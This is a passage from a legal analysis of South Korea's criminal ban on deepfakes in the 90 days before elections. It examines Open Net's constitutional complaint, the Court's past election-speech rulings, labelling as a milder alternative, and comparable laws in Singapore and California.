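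The scope of the phrase "for an election campaign" depends on timing, although the phrase looks clearer because the Act defines campaigning and courts have applied the definition for years. Under the 2016 Supreme Court judgment that the casebook quotes, courts can more easily infer an aim to win votes as election day approaches, even if nobody asks for a vote. The ban applies only in the period when that inference is easiest. An AI clip praising a mayor's response to a flood might be ordinary comment a year before an election but campaigning three weeks before it.

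Several of the commission's distinctions would surprise someone who had read only the statute:

- A politician may send a customary holiday greeting by text message, including a video, because the Act does not treat it as campaigning. If the video is a deepfake and includes an appeal for votes, sending it in the last 90 days is a crime.
- A contender for a party's nomination may use deepfakes in the forms of primary campaigning that the Act lists, such as mailings and joint speeches organised by the party. Posting the same clip online in the last 90 days may violate the ban.

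A campaign lawyer can learn these rules, but a voter who makes a picture on a phone faces the same maximum sentence and is unlikely to consult a casebook of more than 260 pages. The casebook refers unsure readers to a hotline and states that its guidance on deepfakes is general and that the answer may change with the facts of a case.

Even so, vagueness is probably a weaker objection than breadth. The ban clearly covers most of the examples in the complaint. The Constitutional Court also accepts general wording if a person of sound common sense can understand it, as it did with "support or oppose" in *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021). The false-statement offence, which Open Net considers sufficient for harmful deepfakes, has problems with clarity too. Seoul Shinmun's *1·2심 널뛰는 '선거법 허위사실공표'* (2026) reports complaints that trial and appeal courts reach opposite results under it, and proposals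 to limit it to facts that are easy to check, such as education, career and property.

Courts can also reject the commission's interpretation of the Act. On 11 December 2025 the Supreme Court, in *2023두39601* (2025), overturned a judgment that had upheld a request by the commission's Daejeon branch to delete posts from a women's online community. The branch had based its request on the Act's ban on disparaging people by sex. According to Open Net's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026), the court required the disparagement to relate directly to a candidate and to be clearly intended to influence the election. A court could similarly narrow the deepfake ban, for example by applying it only to clips that an ordinary voter would probably take for real. Such a ruling may come too late to help the person who posted the clip, since the Daejeon branch had made its request in April 2020, more than five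 years before the Supreme Court ruled.

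## How the Constitutional Court would judge the ban

### Getting a complaint before the full Court

The Constitutional Court has nine justices, and at least six must vote against a statute to strike it down. In 2016 five justices objected to the rule that stops candidates on parties' proportional lists from giving speeches in public places. In 2026 five objected to limits on campaigning within a party for a place on such a list. Both rules survived, according to the news site iNews24.

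If a law infringes a person's basic rights, that person can file a constitutional complaint directly with the Constitutional Court, as Open Net did. A court trying a case can also refer the law to the Constitutional Court. If the trial court refuses a defendant's request for a referral, the defendant has 30 days to take the question there.

In a direct complaint, the petitioner must show that the law affects them personally, directly and at present. A panel of three justices screens each complaint and can dismiss it without considering the merits. Directness is easy to show for a criminal ban, because nobody has to break a law before challenging it, but personal effect is harder. In June 2026 a panel dismissed a complaint about a shortage of ballot papers in the local elections because the petitioner was not a voter in an affected area, Segye Ilbo reported. Open Net cannot complain on behalf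 of other speakers, so it needs a petitioner who wants to campaign with deepfakes.

The time limit is a more serious obstacle, because Open Net filed 20 months after the ban took effect. The Constitutional Court Act requires petitioners to file within 90 days of learning of an infringement and within one year of the infringement. Anyone the ban affected immediately had until January 2025. Someone who first wanted to use a deepfake in the 2025 presidential campaign would probably have been late too, because the 90 days after that election ended on 1 September.

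Open Net probably filed its complaint in time if it concerns the election that was then still to come. In a 2007 ruling on Koreans abroad who could not vote, the Court treated each election as a new one, so a complaint about a future election could not be late. When Open Net filed, the ban was due to apply again from March 2026.

Open Net's announcement gives no case number and does not identify the petitioner, so it is unclear how the complaint deals with timing. The case appears to be still pending, as no dismissal or ruling had come to light by early December 2026. If a panel does not dismiss a complaint within 30 days, the complaint goes automatically to the full Court, where a decision can take years. In September 2026 the Court rejected a complaint about the law on inter-Korean exchanges after leaving it undecided for four years, according to Financial News.

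### The Court's rulings on election speech

The two decisions that Open Net cites concern a ban with a similar structure. Until August 2023, Article 93(1) of the Act prohibited people from distributing or displaying documents, photographs, recordings and similar material to influence an election if the material supported, opposed or named a party or candidate. The ban applied from 180 days before the vote. The Supreme Court's *2022도8655 공직선거법위반* (2024) sets out how the Constitutional Court rejected it in parts. Decision 2017Hun-Ba100 of 21 July 2022 covered putting up posters and handing out or posting printed matter, and Decision 2023Hun-Ka4 of 23 March 2023 covered scattering printed matter.

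Open Net takes from these decisions the principle that for political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". The 2023 decision was unanimous. According to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court*, the justices did not think the ban in that case was necessary to prevent smears and false information, and they objected that it punished expression that did not clearly harm the fairness of elections.

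Other cases decided in July 2022 involved very mild campaigning. In one, a volunteer had greeted passers-by in 2016 while holding a placard with a candidate's name. Verfassungsblog's *Freeing Political Expression* (2023) explains that the Court found the rule against such displays unnecessary and departed from its 2001 and 2015 decisions. In another, a candidate's father had worn clothes bearing his son's name and party, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. The justices were unanimous in both cases.

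None of the nine justices who decided those cases is still on the Court, so the ruling of 26 November 2026 is a better guide to the present bench. Kwak (2026) reports in *헌재 "'선거 180일전부터 문서 살포 금지' 舊선거법은 위헌"* that the justices unanimously struck down the old ban on scattering documents in the 180 days before an election because it constantly suppressed free speech about elections. The case began with the prosecution of a person who scattered documents supporting Oh Se-hoon two days before the Seoul mayoral by-election of April 2021. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2024 and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court, which referred the law to the Constitutional Court. The National Assembly had already shortened the period to 120 days in 2023, and according to Segye Ilbo, the ruling does not directly affect that rule.

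The objection to punishing harmless expression also applies to a truthful, labelled deepfake. The 2026 case suggests that the government cannot justify a long ban by showing that a short one would be reasonable. The documents in that case went out two days before the vote, when even a very short ban would have applied, but the justices struck down the provision because it covered too much speech for too long.

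The precedents help Open Net least on the length of the ban. In its summary of the 2022 and 2023 decisions, the Supreme Court emphasises that the Assembly had chosen the long period of 180 days without a reasonable standard. The deepfake ban lasts half as long and is shorter than the document ban now in force. It also covers only one technique, while the old rule covered nearly every kind of campaign material. Unlike a leaflet, a deepfake can look like proof that something happened.

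Open Net could also lose votes that it would have won in the document cases. In July 2022 the Court voted 6–3 to strike down a ban on holding assemblies to influence an election during the campaign period, and one more vote for the ban would have saved it. The broadcaster Kim Eo-jun and the journalist Joo Jin-woo had challenged it after prosecutors charged them over rallies before the 2012 general election. According to Heo's *Constitutional Court Rules 'Public Official Election Act' Banning Assemblies During Election Period*, the majority held that an abstract risk to fairness could not justify a blanket ban. Justices Lee Sun-ae, Lee Jong-seok and Lee Young-jin dissented because the law left people free to hold assemblies for any other purpose. A justice who agrees with them could uphold the deepfake ban on the ground that it restricts only campaigning. Pressian reports that the present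 Court split by the same 6–3 margin when it rejected a ban on political activity by foreigners, on the same day as its unanimous ruling on documents.

In 2022 the Court unanimously upheld limits on campaigning with loudspeakers, Heo reports. But in April 2026 it voted 7–2 against a ban on multimedia messages in elections for the heads of cooperatives, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Rules Ban on Multimedia Messages in Cooperative Leader Election Campaigns*. The Court is evidently willing to let the state restrict a tool, at least when the tool itself causes the harm, as a loudspeaker does by being noisy whatever the speaker says. A realistic deepfake might likewise deceive people whatever it depicts, and the government needs the justices to accept this. If they think that labels or truthful content remove most of the harm, the deepfake ban looks more like the ban on multimedia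 messages.

The Court has also been more willing to uphold restrictions close to the vote. Asia Economy reports that it upheld the penalty for campaigning on election day by 5–4, in the case of someone who had sent text messages. That ruling supports a ban for the last few days before an election much better than a ban for the last 90.

### Aim and suitability

The rule against excessive restriction first requires a proper aim. The government would cite fair elections and the protection of voters from deception, and the Court would almost certainly accept both. Open Net does not really dispute them. It could point to the placard decision, which described fairness as a means of realising democracy, not an end in itself, but that argument matters more at the later steps.

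At the second step, the Court considers whether the ban helps to achieve its aim. Open Net can argue that removing truthful, labelled clips does nothing to prevent deception. The government can answer that the ban also removes deceptive clips, and does so faster because officials do not have to prove them false. A law usually passes this step if it contributes to its aim at all, so the government would probably win on this point.

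In December 2011, the Court held by 6–2 that the 180-day ban was unconstitutional insofar as it applied to internet posts and videos, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *English Summary of Decision* (2015). The majority did not consider the ban a suitable way to offset differences in candidates' wealth or prevent smears, partly because almost anyone can campaign online at little cost. AI also makes campaign videos cheaper to produce. The government therefore cannot easily defend the deepfake ban as a way to equalize rich and poor candidates, and has to argue instead that it prevents deception.

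### Whether existing law or labels would be enough

The ban is most likely to fail the third step, least restriction. The government has to show that no milder rule would protect voters about as well.

Open Net argues that the false-statement offence already covers harmful deepfakes, and points out that the election commission took this view of deepfakes presenting false facts before the ban. The argument is sound for the most obvious danger. Someone who tries to defeat a candidate by fabricating a video of him taking a bribe commits this offence and faces the same maximum sentence as under the ban. The Court used similar reasoning in 2022, when it noted in a decision on campaign clothing that the Act already had rules against false statements and slander.

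The offence does have gaps. It covers false facts about candidates and people close to them, so it may not apply to a fake video of a riot that a campaign uses to frighten voters. A video of a synthetic newsreader giving only opinions contains no false fact. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the content was false. Open Net's claim is too broad if "harmful" includes everything that might mislead voters. But the Assembly could close these gaps with a rule against deceptive deepfakes, without banning truthful ones.

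The government's best reply is that proving a claim false takes a long time. In the Ulsan case, Segye Ilbo reported the verdict six months after the election. But the case supports the ban less than it seems to, because the claim about Time magazine was easy to check and a trial under the ban also takes months. The ban saves time mainly when the commission asks a platform to delete a clip.

Even there, officials could often check the key facts quickly. If a clip shows a candidate confessing to something, they can ask her whether she really confessed. She might lie, but the Assembly could punish false declarations. Some videos would still take longer to investigate than a campaign lasts, such as a fake one of a secret meeting that both participants deny and a witness confirms. The Assembly could let the commission order the temporary removal of such videos, which restricts speech much less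 than a prison sentence for everyone who makes or shares them.

Labelling is a stronger alternative because Article 82-8 already requires it outside the 90-day ban period. The Assembly evidently believed that labels protect voters adequately before that period, so the government has to explain why they stop being adequate 90 days before the election. It could argue that voters pay more attention as the election approaches and that there is too little time to rebut a deepfake, but both reasons apply mainly to the last week or two.

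People remove labels, but anyone who cuts one off and reposts the clip for a campaign breaks the labelling rule. Someone willing to do that might well ignore a ban too. A ban helps when a clip has been reposted many times, because officials do not have to find out who removed the label. The Assembly could gain part of this benefit by requiring labels that cover enough of the picture to be hard to crop out. It could also raise the penalty for removing them, which is now only an administrative fine.

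Some viewers will miss even intact labels, so the case may depend on how much protection the Court demands from a milder rule. If a labelling rule has to prevent as much deception as a complete ban, it will probably not meet that standard. The Court has been less demanding in its election cases. In January 2021, for instance, it rejected a rule that required news sites to verify the names of people who commented on candidates during the campaign, although anonymous comments can spread lies.

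From 1 March 2027, Japan will require people who distribute election material online to label images and videos that they made or altered with AI, according to its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The duty does not cover minor alterations, or illustrations and animation that nobody would mistake for real footage. The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure and allows lighter treatment of evident satire and fiction, according to Verfassungsblog. These laws make it harder for the Korean government to argue that a ban is unavoidable, though they do not show that labels work.

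### Balancing the interests

At the last step the Court compares what the public gains with what speakers lose. The government can argue that an election distorted by a deepfake is hard to rerun, while campaigners, who can still write, draw, speak and film, lose only one technique for 90 days.

Open Net's best answer is that the deepfake ban carries much heavier penalties than the old document ban, which allowed at most two years in prison or a fine of 4 million won. The deepfake ban's maximum sentence is more than three times as long, and its minimum fine is 10 million won. A fine of 1 million won is enough to cost an offender the right to vote and stand for office, and a winning candidate her seat. A judge can reduce the fine for mitigating circumstances, but it would normally stay far above that threshold, so a candidate could lose her seat over a truthful, labelled video of her own pledges.

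On balance, the ban as written probably fails this test, mainly because the labelling rule is an obvious alternative. But a win for Open Net might not end the restriction at once. If the Court struck down the ban, no labelling rule would replace it, so people could use unlabelled deepfakes in the last three months of a campaign unless the content was otherwise illegal. The Court often avoids such gaps by declaring a law inconsistent with the Constitution and giving the Assembly time to amend it. It did so in March 2023, when it kept the rule on printed matter in force until 31 May 2024. It did so again in the ruling on multimedia messages because it was worried about a legal vacuum. The Assembly might then just shorten the ban, as it did with documents.

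### Singapore and California

Open Net overstates its case when it calls the ban unprecedented worldwide. Singapore passed a criminal ban on election deepfakes in October 2024, a year before Open Net filed its complaint. California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes in September 2024, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. But both laws are narrower than Korea's ban.

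| | South Korea | Singapore | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any realistic deepfake used for a campaign | Realistic online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not | Deceptive digital content likely to harm a candidate, and some content about officials and voting |
| Period | 90 days before the vote | From the writ of election to the close of polls (18 days in 2025) | 120 days before the vote, and 60 days after it for some content |
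| Main exceptions | None for labels, satire or consent | Private messages and authorised news agencies | Labelled satire, and labelled fakes that candidates make of themselves |
| Maximum sanction | Seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won | 12 months in prison, a fine of S$1,000, or both | Damages and court orders |

Singapore's law is the closer parallel. Like Korea's, it requires no proof of probable harm, and labelling a clip is no defence. In a Verfassungsblog article, Lasse Schuldt describes both as blanket bans under which a clip's content is irrelevant, which is accurate for Korea but less so for Singapore, where the ban applies only if the candidate did not say or do what the clip shows. Singapore's ban would not cover an AI reconstruction of a speech that a candidate actually gave, or a picture of a railway station with no candidate in it. Defendants in Singapore also have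 a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false. Singapore is still a weak model for the Korean justices, because its courts have held that proportionality was never part of Singapore law.

California's law covered a longer period than Korea's but required malice, meaning that the person knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Christopher Kohls challenged it after making a parody advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. The law allowed labelled satire, but the label had to be so large that it could fill the screen. Judge John Mendez held that the law violated the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, because the state had less restrictive ways to deal with election falsehoods. The First Amendment protects political falsehoods more strongly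 than Korean law does, so the Korean justices could well uphold a law like California's, but Korea's broader ban is harder to defend.
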